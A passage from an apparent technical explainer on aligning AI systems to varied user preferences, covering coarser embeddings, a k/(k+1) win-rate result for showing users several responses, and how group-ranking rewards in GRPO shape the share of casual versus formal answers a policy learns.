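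In the paper's experiments on simulated preferences, jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the embeddings became more detailed. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A detailed embedding that keeps all the information in a coarser one can reproduce every score the coarser one allows, so its lowest possible total error can't be higher. A rise in the total must therefore come from something other than the added detail, such as imperfect fitting or limits on the scores. A developer who makes the embedding coarser to remove cycles may only be hiding the disagreement.

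### Showing users several responses

An assistant can also give users several responses and let them choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a policy that generates $k$ responses and competes against a rival that generates one. The policy wins if the user prefers at least one of its responses to the rival's. They prove that the best win rate a policy can guarantee against every rival is

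$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

which is 50% for one response, 67% for two and 75% for three.

An equilibrium policy of a game with $k+1$ players achieves this rate. Each player submits one response, and a random user picks a favourite, with ties broken at random. If all the players use the same policy, each wins with probability $1/(k+1)$. If that shared policy is an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another, so a rival facing $k$ independent samples from it wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

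Sampling a Nash policy several times can't guarantee the same benefit. If 60% of users like casual answers and 40% like formal ones, the Nash policy always writes casually. Three samples from it are all casual, so 40% of users still prefer a rival that writes formally. As the majority shrinks towards half, so does the policy's win rate, however many responses it generates. Extra samples are useful only if they differ, so the equilibrium policy of the larger game has to vary its responses.

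In the main version of the theory, each user has a fixed ranking, so an extra response can only help. But an extra response could overwhelm a real user, like the shopper Bernheim and Rangel describe who picks strawberry jam over any other single flavour but buys nothing when there are thirty. It could also act as a decoy for another response. Showing users several responses does make it easier to match their set in training, because the developer can show annotators sets of the same size, generated and arranged in the same way, and record which response they pick.

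Cai and Zheng also suggest that a small model could choose one of the $k$ responses for the user. The user would then see only that response, and any dependence on the choice set would come from the small model.

### Rewards from ranking a group

Some training methods compare several samples from the policy with one another. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, generates a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If a reward model scores each response separately, subtracting the average doesn't change their order. But if a judge ranks the whole group, each response's reward depends directly on the other responses.

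The target then depends on what the judge reports. Suppose again that 60% of users like casual answers, and a randomly chosen user judges each group. If the user ranks the whole group and each response's reward is the share of others it beats, casual answers get a higher average reward whatever the mix of styles. Without a drift penalty, the policy ends up producing only casual answers, as a Nash policy would.

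If the user picks only the best response, the result depends on the group size $K$. Let $s$ be the share of casual answers the policy writes. Training raises that share when casual answers win more often than they appear, so it settles where

$$0.6\,\big[1-(1-s)^K\big] + 0.4\,s^K = s$$

The left side is the probability that the winning answer is casual. Users who like casual answers pick one if the group contains any, and the other users pick one only if every answer in the group is casual.

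| What the user reports | Group size | Casual share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Any | 100% |
| Best response | 2 | 100% |
| Best response | 3 | 80% |
| Best response | 4 | 68% |
| Best response | Very large | Close to 60% |

Best-only judging with $K$ samples is the same game as Cai and Zheng's with $K$ players. Similar answers split the vote, so a style earns less reward as it becomes more common, which keeps some of the minority's style in the policy. Similar answers also split the vote when developers fitted a logit to choices from larger sets, but in that case the split distorted a fixed score.

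These calculations assume the judge's tastes are fixed and as varied as the users'. A single AI judge that always prefers casual answers would push the policy to 100% in every row. If flawed near-copies also make the judge favour the response they resemble, the policy's most common style could gain an advantage, because it supplies the most near-copies. A developer can check for this by placing the same response in several groups of similar quality, some with near-copies of it and some without, and comparing its average rank against the same rivals in the two kinds of group.
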